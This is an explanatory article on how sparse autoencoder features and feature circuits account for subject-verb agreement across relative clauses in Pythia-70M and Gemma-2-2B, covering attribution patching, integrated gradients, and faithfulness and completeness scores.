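# Sparse dictionary features and feature circuits for agreement and syntax in language models

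## Agreement, relative clauses and sparse dictionaries

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Such models usually pick the right form of an English verb, although nobody programmed rules of grammar into them. Since 2023, a growing line of research has tried to explain such abilities by analyzing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each list as a sum of a few *features* from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers then work out which features make each verb form more likely. Subject-verb agreement suits this work because there are only two candidate answers, one of them plainly wrong, and because linguists have already described the rule in detail.

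### The agreement task

An English verb in the third person of the present tense has two forms, and the head of its subject decides between them: *the key is*, *the keys are*. The head is the noun at the core of the subject phrase. When it stands right before the verb, a model needs very little grammar to get the form right. The following sentence needs more:

> The athlete that the managers like does/do …

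In *the athlete that the managers like*, the subject is *athlete*, so the correct verb is *does*, not *do*. The words *that the managers like* form a relative clause (RC), a clause that modifies a noun. This clause puts the plural noun *managers* closer to the verb than *athlete* is, so a model that made the verb agree with the most recent noun would produce *do*. A noun between the subject and the verb is a *distractor*, and linguists call it an *attractor* when its number differs from the subject's.

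Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, explained why relative clauses make agreement difficult. The clause typically contains a verb that agrees with the attractor (*managers like*), which reinforces the wrong number. The attractor is often a subject too, so the rule "agree with the most recent subject" also fails. English speakers can also drop *that*, leaving no word to mark where the clause begins.

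They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word after another, to predict whether the coming verb in sentences from Wikipedia would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83 percent of cases, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Subject and verb are often neighbours, and a version of the network that saw only the nouns still got about 95 percent right. With exactly one attractor between subject and verb, the full network's error rate was 3.2 percent without a relative clause, 9.9 percent with one, and 25 percent when the relative clause omitted *that*.

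Current models are transformers, a later design, and are far larger. They have little trouble with simple agreement but still show attraction. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that transformer language models reliably reproduce the human effect when the distractor is in a prepositional phrase, and *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) notes that both people and models generally make more errors as the number of attractors grows. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) cautiously suggests that the models have no general agreement rule and rely on narrower patterns and surface heuristics. Error rates alone are unlikely to settle this, because a good enough set of heuristics produces the same verbs as a real rule on most sentences, so researchers also study the models' internal computations.

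The usual test compares two probabilities. As *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes it, the researcher feeds the model a sentence up to the verb and checks whether the singular or the plural form comes out as more probable. The sentences that recur in the feature studies go back to Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, who generated them from templates. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, adapted four of the structures, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the same four. Every sentence has a partner that differs only in the number of the subject:

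| Type | Sentence up to the verb | Right verb | Partner sentence | Right verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

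In the simple and within-clause types, the subject directly precedes the verb, so the nearest-noun rule always works. In the two "across" types, the rule works for exactly one sentence of each pair, because the subject changes number and the distractor does not. For example, it predicts the wrong verb form after *the secretary near the cars*, but the correct one after *the secretaries near the cars*, where both nouns happen to be plural.

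Distance does not explain why the across types are hard. Finlayson and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences with adverbs before the verb, such as *The father openly and deliberately avoids*. The adverbs had little effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form, but a prepositional phrase of the same length weakened it. They also found two separate agreement mechanisms in GPT-2, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. A result for the simple type may therefore not carry over to agreement across a relative clause, so it is useful to keep the four types separate.

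### What a transformer computes

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, for which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer the name *residual stream*. A layer never replaces this vector. It adds to it, in two steps, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write in roughly this form:

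> x_mid = x + Σ_h attn_h(x; vectors at this and all earlier positions)
>
> x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The first line describes the attention heads, numbered h. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the vector at the current position. Only the heads move information from one token to another. The second line describes the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. In the Pythia models, one of which is used heavily in the agreement studies, both steps take the same input x and run in parallel, but their outputs are added in the same way.

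After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities.

In the earlier example, *The athlete that the managers like*, the model predicts the next verb from the vector at the sixth word, *like*, but the subject's singular number first appears at the second, *athlete*. MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so an attention head, or a chain of them, must carry the singular number to *like* without letting the plural from *managers*, the fifth word, outweigh it. Any account of how the model handles this sentence must explain where that transfer happens and what singles out the right noun.

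### From neurons to features

An activation is hard to interpret one coordinate at a time because a single coordinate often responds to unrelated things. Each coordinate is called a *neuron*, though some researchers use the word only for coordinates inside the MLP layers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

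A possible cause is *superposition*. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons if it gives each property its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and if only a few properties are present at any moment. Text seems to meet that condition, since any one token has only a handful of the properties that tokens can have. If the hypothesis is right, then directions are the units to look for, and an SAE is a way to find them without labels. It decomposes an activation x as

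> x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

where v_i is the direction of feature i (a vector of length one), f_i(x) is the strength of that feature on this token (zero or positive), b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the *reconstruction error*, whatever the rest of the sum fails to rebuild. To invent an example, the activation at *managers* might come out as a strong plural-noun feature plus a weaker feature for occupations plus a few dozen others, with something left over.

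An encoder computes the strengths with one matrix multiplication, followed by a function called ReLU that sets negative results to zero. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has coordinates. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, have 64 features for every coordinate. Almost all of these features are inactive on any given token. In the model's residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features are active per token, depending on the layer.

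Training adjusts the directions and the encoder to make this quantity small over a very large number of activations:

> L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, the sum above without ε(x). The first term is the squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter sum. Neither term measures grammar or next-token prediction. If a plural-noun feature appears, it is because a plural direction helps reconstruct activations with a short sum. A feature can therefore be useful for reconstruction and have no influence on the verb. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the model's output is then a check that the SAE was not trained to pass.

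The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- L1, the version above and the one that Bricken and colleagues used, penalises the sum of the strengths, and as a side effect makes the active features weaker than they should be.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted to language models, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.
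- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes anything below it, and penalises the number of active features instead of their sum.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, consist of nested dictionaries that must each rebuild x alone, which pushes the earliest features to stay general.

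Marks and colleagues used the L1 type for Pythia-70M and a published set of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google.

An SAE learns to reconstruct the activation it receives. A *transcoder* has almost the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a cross-layer transcoder also learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

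Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 100. The features with the largest effect on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62, and the corresponding neurons averaged 30. However, the raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, and they often labelled features by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked syntactic patterns such as "plural nouns", which matters for judging features involved in grammar. Arora and colleagues also question the premise that neurons make poor building blocks. They find that inside the MLP layers, small sets of neurons can account for agreement about as well as small sets of SAE features do.

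### Parts of speech, dependencies and constituents

To ask whether a feature matches a grammatical category, one needs a list of categories. Many studies of language models can borrow theirs from Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates sentences on a common scheme; its second version, which *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) presents, offered annotated text in 90 languages. Here is an analysis in that style of *The athlete that the managers like does yoga*:

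| Word | Part of speech | Number | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | | athlete | determiner |
| athlete | noun | singular | does | subject |
| that | pronoun | | like | object |
| the | determiner | | managers | determiner |
| managers | noun | plural | like | subject |
| like | verb | plural | athlete | relative clause |
| does | verb | singular | (none) | root |
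| yoga | noun | singular | does | object |

A *part of speech* is the class a word belongs to, such as noun or verb. The scheme records number (singular or plural) separately, as a property of the word's form, so a "plural noun" feature combines two labels.

A *dependency relation* is a labelled link from one word to the word it depends on. A verb agrees in number with the word that depends on it as its subject. *Managers* is the subject of *like*, so it does not determine the number of *does*. Universal Dependencies' *acl relcl* guidelines also give *that* a role inside the relative clause. Here it is the object of *like* and refers to the athlete.

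A *constituent* is a group of words that behaves as one unit. *The athlete that the managers like* is a constituent, and a speaker could replace it with *she*. It contains smaller constituents, including *the managers* and the clause *that the managers like*. A clause boundary is the edge of a constituent like that clause.

Some of these categories are harder for a feature to match than others. A feature could match plural nouns fairly well with something like a list of word forms, such as *managers*, *cars* and *parents*. A list would not work for subjects, because *athlete* can be a subject in one sentence and an object in the next. The end of a relative clause is harder still to match. In the athlete sentence, the clause ends on *like*, an ordinary verb after which the clause could just as well have continued, as in *like to watch*.

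### Two questions about the evidence

The first question for the studies of agreement and syntax is whether the features match categories like these. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This is a demanding standard because the feature must be active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of *don't stop* and *can't stop*. The explanation "the word *stop*" scored well on an automatic test, although it covers many cases where the feature stays at zero. A "subject" feature that is active on only some subjects could pass such a test in the same way.

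There is also some reason to expect SAEs to do poorly at detecting grammatical concepts. Peng and colleagues review large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts that the researcher had named beforehand, and they argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to specify. Nouns, subjects and clauses are very well specified in advance. Tracing a behaviour is a different kind of task, though, because the researcher supplies pairs of sentences and two verb forms without specifying clause boundaries as something to look for.

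The second question is how faithful the resulting *circuits* are. A circuit is the set of features, and the links between them, that most affect the choice of verb. Researchers rank features by their indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference between the two verbs changes when one feature is set to its value on the partner sentence. They then measure faithfulness, the share of the preference that remains when everything outside the circuit is held at its average. A circuit of clearly labelled features may still account for only a small part of the behaviour. If a circuit accounts for nearly all of it, that may be because the circuit includes reconstruction errors, which have no labels.

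## How a sparse feature circuit is computed and scored

Marks and colleagues find an agreement circuit by comparing a model's activations on two sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. Their method needs a model, SAEs for many places inside it, and a set of such pairs, typically about a hundred. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and compute m, its preference for one verb form over the other.
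2. Write every activation as a sum of features plus a reconstruction error. Each feature and each error, at each token, becomes a *node*.
3. Estimate how much each node affects m, average the estimates over all pairs, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold.
4. Do the same for the *edges*, the links between the remaining nodes.
5. On new pairs, disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the preference survives.

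Steps 3 and 4 use approximations that work badly in some parts of the model, and the score in step 5 depends heavily on how disabling a node is defined.

### The pair and the measure

One sentence of the pair has the label *clean* and the other the label *patch*. If the clean sentence starts *The teacher* and the patch sentence starts *The teachers*, the measure is

> m = log P(are) − log P(is)

where P is the model's probability for the next token. A model that gets agreement right has a negative m on the clean sentence and a positive m on the patch sentence. As Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching*, a difference of log-probabilities equals the difference of the two logits, so Arora and colleagues, who define m with logits, measure the same quantity.

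Taking a difference removes much that is unrelated to number, such as computation that makes a verb likely at this point in the sentence and so raises *is* and *are* alike. Pairing the sentences removes still more, because whatever the two sentences share doesn't affect the comparison. Nanda recommends such closely matched pairs because any input activates many circuits at once, and most of them run identically on both sentences.

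This limits what a circuit can show about syntax. If a feature has the same strength on both sentences, swapping one value for the other changes nothing, so the feature scores exactly zero even if the model needs it. For example, the word *that* is there whether the subject is *athlete* or *athletes*, so a feature that only detects the start of a relative clause could never enter the circuit. If a clause-boundary detector does appear in the circuit, its strength must depend at least slightly on whether the subject is singular or plural.

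Marks and colleagues changed the verbs in the Finlayson sentences. Their published code includes a list of only those verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token in Pythia, because m compares probabilities for a single next token. They find circuits on one set of pairs and score them on another. Arora and colleagues use 300 pairs to find circuits and 40 to score them.

### Features and errors as nodes

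An SAE is not part of the language model, so changing one of its features does nothing to the verb until someone connects the two. Marks and colleagues do this by replacing each activation x, while the model runs, with its own decomposition:

> x ← Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

The right-hand side equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same. But a researcher can now change a single strength f_i, leave the other terms alone, and see how m changes.

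Pythia-70M has 19 dictionaries, one for the token embeddings (the vectors the model starts from) and one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each of its six layers. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, so there are about 620,000 possible feature nodes per token. Most of them have no effect on a given pair of sentences, because a feature has no effect if it is inactive on both. The average numbers of active features that Marks and colleagues report for the 19 dictionaries add up to around 1,900 per token.

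The error at each place and token is a vector of 512 numbers, but the method treats it as a single node. The error may contain many kinds of information, and the method keeps or drops them all together.

### The indirect effect and its cheap estimate

As a formula, the *indirect effect* of a node a is:

> IE(a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

do(a = a_patch) means setting the node to its value from the patch sentence and recomputing all later layers. A positive effect means that this value moves the model towards the patch sentence's verb.

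Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per node. For *The athlete that the managers like*, activations can differ between the two sentences at five tokens, since the first *The* comes before the subject. With 1,900 active features per token, one pair takes nearly 10,000 runs, and a hundred pairs take close to a million.

*Attribution patching*, which Nanda introduced, replaces all these runs with one gradient calculation. It treats m as a straight-line function of the node, with the slope that m has at the clean value:

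> IE_atp(a) = ∇_a m (at a = a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇_a m is the change in m per unit of change in a. Running the model once on each sentence gives the node values. One backward pass, as in training, gives the gradients for every node at once. Nanda estimates that the method is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for all attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token text.

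In an example with invented numbers, a plural-noun feature has strength 0 on *teacher* and 3 on *teachers*, and the gradient of m with respect to it is 0.5. Its estimated effect is 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 1.5. Since m is a difference of logarithms, the feature alone would multiply the probability of *are* relative to *is* by about 4.5. The feature has a gradient even though its strength on the clean sentence is zero, because the gradient depends only on how m responds when the activation moves in the feature's direction.

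These gradients are zero for every feature if the error term is recomputed as ε = x − x̂ whenever a feature changes, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Suppose, with invented one-dimensional numbers, that x is 10 and x̂ is 8, so ε is 2. If a stronger feature raises x̂ to 9, ε falls to 1 and the sum x̂ + ε is still 10, so the later layers receive the same activation as before.

Marks and colleagues fix this with a *stop-gradient*, which makes the software treat ε as a constant during the backward pass. The sum then rises to the correct value, 11. The stop-gradient also interferes with the gradients for nodes in earlier layers, so the researchers restore them by copying the gradient at the rebuilt activation directly to the original one.

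### Where one gradient is not enough

Marks and colleagues compared the estimate with exact indirect effects on 30 inputs from their across-relative-clause data. The estimate was generally close for both features and errors, except in the layer 0 MLP and the early-layer residual stream, where attribution patching underestimated the true effects.

Nanda had seen similar failures in GPT-2 Small, on a task about names instead of verbs, and offers two explanations. First, a straight-line approximation works best for changes that are small relative to the rest of the residual stream, because the model rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Early in the model the stream contains little else, so a change to one part of it is relatively large. Second, the layer 0 MLP of GPT-2 Small seems to work largely as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens,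 and there is no particular reason for the model to behave smoothly between two of them.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes an extreme case in which the gradient is zero at the starting value, so the estimate is zero however large the real effect is. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two kinds of failure that lead to such false negatives. False negatives do more damage than false positives in a circuit search, because researchers can patch the nodes that make it into the circuit exactly and find any that scored too high, but they don't go back to check the nodes that were left out.

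For their agreement circuits Marks and colleagues therefore use *integrated gradients*, which average the slope over several points between the two values:

> IE_ig(a) = (1/N) Σ_α ∇_a m (at α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

They use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The first gradient is therefore at the patch value, and the last is one step short of the clean value.

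Suppose the gradient for the invented plural feature is 0.5 at strength 0 but grows steadily to 1.1 at strength 3. The true effect is then 2.4. Attribution patching still gives 1.5, because it uses only the first slope. The ten gradients average 0.83, which gives an estimate of 2.49. With more steps the estimate would approach 2.4, because the average slope over the whole range times the change in strength equals the change in m when only this node changes.

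The better estimate takes more computation, and the amount grows with both the number of steps and the depth of the model, because the ten gradient calculations can cover many nodes in parallel only if none of those nodes is downstream of another. Arora and colleagues also point out that "integrated gradients" can mean several things when applied inside a network. The original technique gradually changes the model's input from one value to another, whereas Marks and colleagues keep the sentence fixed and change the node's value, as if the node were an input. Arora and colleagues warn that such variants may not have the properties that justified the original. For their own neuron circuits, they replace integrated gradients with RelP, which needs only one backward pass.

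Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the main error of attribution patching to the layers after the node. They write the error as

> true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where δ is the change in the node and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, which describes how the slope itself changes. Earlier repairs had looked at the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger in three model families, and almost uncorrelated with the local kind. This makes sense for SAE features. A feature enters the activation in a perfectly straight line, as its strength times a fixed direction, so any bend in its effect on m must arise further along.

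Their correction adds the ½ δᵀHδ term to the estimate. In the invented example the second derivative is 0.2, so the correction is ½ × 3² × 0.2 = 0.9, which raises the estimate from 1.5 to exactly 2.4. The correction is not exact in real networks, but in their hardest test, a version that applies it in several steps was more accurate than integrated gradients and took less than a third of the computation. They leave the additional curvature of SAE encoders to future work, so it is not yet known how much feature circuits would benefit.

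Even an exact indirect effect can understate a node's importance, because it is measured by changing one node at a time. Suppose two features both carry the subject's number and either alone is enough for correct agreement. Switching one to plural leaves the other at singular, so the model's verb prediction may hardly change. Both features would then score close to zero, although disabling them together would severely disrupt agreement. Nanda raises this redundancy problem for patching in general.

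### Which nodes and edges stay

Marks and colleagues average a node's estimates over all pairs and keep the node if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold, T_N. They used 0.1 for agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M. Because the threshold applies to absolute values, a circuit also contains nodes that consistently push the model towards the wrong verb. T_N has no correct value. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, and thresholds differ between tasks and models, so a circuit's size is hard to interpret without its threshold.

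An edge connects an upstream node u to a downstream node d. Its weight should be the part of u's effect on m that goes directly into d and from there to the output. The difficulty is that u may also affect d through nodes in between, and those routes have edges of their own. To avoid counting them twice, Marks and colleagues hold all intermediate nodes at their clean values:

> IE(u → d) ≈ ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean), with every node between u and d constant

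Read from right to left, the formula multiplies the change in u by the direct response of d to u, and then by the response of m to d. Suppose the invented plural feature again rises by 3, each unit of that rise directly adds 0.4 to a verb-form feature in a later layer, and each unit of the verb-form feature adds 0.6 to m. The edge weight is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.72. The plural feature's total effect was 1.5 by the one-gradient estimate, so the remaining 0.78 reaches m by other routes. In practice, additional stop-gradients hold the intermediate nodes constant. The edge threshold for the same Pythia circuit was 0.01, a tenth of the node threshold.

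Edge effects are less well supported than node effects. The edge formula takes both gradients at the clean values, so it relies on a single point even where the node effects come from ten steps. It also gives zero on any pair where d is inactive on the clean sentence, because a tiny change in u leaves d at zero. The comparison with exact effects covered only nodes.

### Averaging over sentences and adding over positions

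The sentences in each agreement dataset follow the same template. In the across-relative-clause set, for instance, the second word is always the subject and the fifth is always the distractor. Marks and colleagues therefore average each node's effect over sentences but not over token positions. The same plural feature at the second word and at the fifth word counts as two nodes, each with its own effect. This separation is important for studying agreement, where the question is how a model uses the number of one noun and disregards that of another.

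Their experiments on ordinary text cannot do this, because the fifth token of one sentence has nothing in common with the fifth token of the next. There they first add up a feature's effects over all positions and then average over examples, so each feature appears in the circuit only once. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes two ways in which such sums mislead. To illustrate both with invented numbers:

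- A feature with an effect of 0.90 at the subject and −0.85 at the end of the relative clause has a sum of 0.05. It falls below a threshold of 0.1, although it matters at both places.
- A feature with an effect of 0.05 at each of six positions has a sum of 0.30, and so outranks a feature with an effect of 0.25 at the subject and none elsewhere.

Keeping positions separate avoids both problems, but the resulting circuit describes only one template. For example, a circuit with a plural feature at the second word does not show whether the model would use that feature for a subject at the seventh word.

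Averaging over sentences can also hide features that matter for only a few words. A feature that is active only on the word *athlete* might have an effect of 1.5 where that word occurs, but if it occurs in 4 of 100 pairs, the average is 0.06 and the feature is left out of the circuit. The method therefore favours features that work for many nouns. This suits a search for a general agreement mechanism, but it could make a model that stores number separately for each word appear to have fewer relevant parts than it does.

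### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues run the model on new sentences with every node outside C *mean-ablated*, which means set to its average value over the dataset. Let m(C) be the average of m in these runs, m(M) the average for the intact model, and m(∅) the average with all nodes ablated. Then

> faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A score of 1 means the circuit alone produces the full average preference, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. Subtracting m(∅) is necessary because a model with only average activations may still lean towards one verb form.

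*Completeness* applies the same formula to everything except the circuit, written M∖C:

> completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

When the circuit is removed, the ideal score is 0. If the model still produces the right verb forms, the circuit is missing parts that can do the same job. This test could reveal redundant features that each scored too low to be kept.

This example uses invented numbers to show both scores together. Here m is the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, so m is positive when the right verb has the higher probability. Reversing the sign of m changes neither score.

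| Nodes that keep their own values | m | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (M) | 4 | 1, by definition |
| Only the circuit (C) | 1.235 | faithfulness (1.235 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.21 |
| All except the circuit (M∖C) | 0.675 | completeness (0.675 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.05 |
| None (∅) | 0.5 | 0, by definition |

The two scores need not add up to 1. In this example, almost nothing remains without the circuit, but the circuit also needs much of the rest of the model. Its faithfulness is 0.21, the same as for the small relative-clause circuits that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand. With m at 1.235, the right verb is still about 3.4 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 55 times in the intact model, so a faithfulness of 0.21 does not mean that the circuit picks the right verb 21 percent of the time. The scores can also fall outside 0 to 1. For example, if the nodes outside a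 circuit mostly favour the wrong verb, ablating them can push faithfulness above 1.

Marks and colleagues compute a separate average for each token position. This makes the test easier in one respect, because an ablated node keeps whatever is common to all sentences of the template. If a feature is equally active on every *that* at the third word, its average equals its normal value, and ablating it changes nothing. A circuit can therefore score well without any of the features that recognise the sentence structure, as long as these do not vary between sentences. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's response to particular nouns and verbs a circuit carries, while the averages supply the information about the template.

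Marks and colleagues also leave the first third of each circuit out of the scores, because features in early layers tend to respond to specific tokens, and the sentences used to find a circuit do not contain the same tokens as the sentences used to test it. An early feature for *athlete*, for example, does not help if the test sentence is about a different noun. In Pythia-70M, their evaluation starts at layer 2, the third of six layers, and leaves the earlier ones untouched.

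This is a fair way to avoid penalising a circuit for its vocabulary, but it narrows the claim. By layer 2 the model may already represent which nouns are plural, and the score does not depend on whether the circuit explains how. The score measures only the later part of the process, in which the subject's number has to reach the last token and affect the verb. Even for that part, it tests only the choice of nodes. Because the ablation never cuts an edge, a circuit with the right nodes but entirely wrong edges would get the same score.

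## The circuit for agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Marks and colleagues computed circuits for all four sentence types in both models, then examined the across-relative-clause circuits node by node. Labelling features by hand is slow, so they set the node threshold high enough to leave few nodes while keeping faithfulness above 0.2. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. The scores match because the researchers aimed for that level, so they don't show that the two models are equally easy to explain.

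### From *girls* to *have*

The main stages are the same in both models, and one sentence can illustrate them:

> The girls that the teacher sees have/has …

In Pythia, all 86 nodes are at three of the six words:

| Word | Features | Error nodes | Place in the model | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| girls | 48 | 8 | embeddings; MLP outputs and residual stream in layers 0–4 | detect the noun's number |
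| that | 5 | 4 | layers 2–3 | detect the start of a phrase or clause |
| sees | 16 | 5 | layers 4–5 | detect its end and promote verb forms |

The features at *girls* are *number detectors*. The circuit is an average over many sentences, so it also includes features for other nouns that can appear in this position. In Marks and colleagues' annotated diagram, many features in the embeddings and early MLP layers have labels for single words, such as "boy", "mothers" and "doctors". Later labels are mostly broader, such as "plural nouns" and "plural professions". Number therefore seems to be tied to particular words at first and to become more general over the next few layers. The circuit also includes features for singular words, because changing *boy* to *boys* switches them off, which can also shift the model towards a plural verb.

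The circuit has *boundary detectors* at the word *that*. These features respond to the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause. Their labels include "prepositions and relative pronouns" and "relative pronouns", but also "tokens after plural nouns", which suggests sensitivity to number. A feature that detected only the word *that* could not have entered the circuit, so even the features whose labels don't mention number must respond to the subject's number, most likely because attention has already copied it to *that*.

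No node at *the* or *teacher* passed the threshold in Pythia, but the model may still use the distractor. *Teacher* is singular in both sentences of the pair, so anything the model computes from that word's number alone cancels out. The circuit therefore cannot show how the model keeps the singular *teacher* from making *has* more likely. Finding that mechanism would require pairs in which the distractor changes number but the subject does not.

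Attention carries the subject's number to *sees*, where the last 21 nodes are. Some features there have labels like "end of plural NPs, promotes plural verbs" (an NP, or noun phrase, is a noun with its modifiers). Others just promote singular or plural verbs, and Marks and colleagues call these *verb form discriminators*. When the subject is *girls*, together they make *have* more likely relative to *has*.

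Marks and colleagues describe two pathways through these nodes. In the first, features that detect the subject's number promote matching verb forms, whatever the sentence structure. The second starts with the same number detectors but uses the boundary detectors to move the number information to the end of the relative clause. These pathways are the least secure part of their account because the faithfulness score does not test the edges that form them.

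A larger Pythia model provides some independent support for the second pathway. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B handles sentences such as *The key to the cabinet is*. They found that one attention head carries most of the number information to the last word. They changed what this head received from one earlier word at a time. Changing the input from the preposition had about half as much effect as changing the input from the subject, while the distractor and its article had almost none. The preposition itself never changes, so the head must be receiving a copy of the subject's number from that position.

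Ferrando and Costa-jussà, in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a similar final step in Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma-2-2B. One attention head writes most of the signal for the subject's number to the last position, and a small set of neurons in the final MLP layers reads it.

### Number trackers in Gemma

Gemma's circuit has one group of features that Pythia's lacks, the *noun-phrase number trackers*. These detect the number of the noun that heads a phrase and stay active until the phrase ends. Throughout the phrase they promote the matching verb form, most strongly at the last token. In the example, the whole phrase is *the girls that the teacher sees*, so a plural tracker would still be active at *sees*, where it would favour *have*.

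The example tracker that Marks and colleagues show is in the residual stream at layer 12 of 26. It is active on plural noun phrases, but not on singular distractor phrases inside them. In the example sentence it should therefore be active on *girls* and *that*, inactive on *the teacher*, and active again on *sees*. A memory of the most recent noun's number would still be singular at *sees*. Of all the features in the two circuits, this one comes closest to representing a constituent.

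A feature for "the next verb will be plural" would fit the same pattern about as well. The next verb should be singular after *The girls that the teacher* and plural after *sees*, so this feature would also switch off at *teacher* and back on at *sees*, without representing any phrase. Prepositions could help to separate the two descriptions. In *the girls near the teacher*, a tracker should stay active on *near*, but a feature for an immediately following plural verb should not, because *have* cannot come straight after *near*.

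Pythia might also have trackers that its SAEs did not isolate or whose effects fall below the threshold of 0.1. In Gemma's circuit, some SAE features are active almost exclusively on the special token at the start of every text. These features can have large effects on the output, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them and left them out of the annotation.

### How many nodes the behaviour takes

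Marks and colleagues also lowered the threshold to get larger, more faithful circuits, and compared these with circuits of neurons, which they found by the same method:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled relative-clause circuit (faithfulness 0.21) | 86 nodes | 223 nodes |
| Feature circuit for most of the behaviour | about 100 nodes | about 500 nodes |
| Neuron circuit for half of the behaviour | about 1,500 neurons | about 50,000 neurons |

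The first two numbers for Pythia look inconsistent, since 14 more nodes seem unlikely to raise faithfulness from 0.21 to more than half. However, the figure of 100 summarises all four sentence types, including the two in which the verb directly follows its subject, and the relative-clause circuit may need more nodes than the others. Either way, combining the figures to claim that the labelled circuit explains most of the behaviour would be a mistake.

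*RelP* (2025), which introduced the RelP estimation method, reports the same contrast for Pythia. About 100 features account for most of the behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons account for half of it. This suggests that the result does not depend on integrated gradients, but the experiment used the same SAEs, so it does not test whether another dictionary would work as well.

The contrast also overstates the advantage of features. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing error nodes, which are whole vectors, with single neurons is unfair. The result also depends on which neurons are used, since the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues used did about as well as features.

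Small circuits look better when measured by completeness. Ablating a few nodes from a feature circuit eliminates the model's preference for the right verb, even with every reconstruction error left in place. With neurons, the same result takes hundreds of ablations in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Some nodes are therefore essential to the behaviour, although a small circuit cannot produce much of it alone.

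That leaves nearly four fifths of the average preference outside the labelled circuits. The missing nodes might be weaker members of the same groups, in which case the account of *girls*, *that* and *sees* would still hold but need more detail. They might instead do something that the labelled nodes don't. The labels alone are not enough to tell, because Marks and colleagues labelled only the nodes above the threshold.

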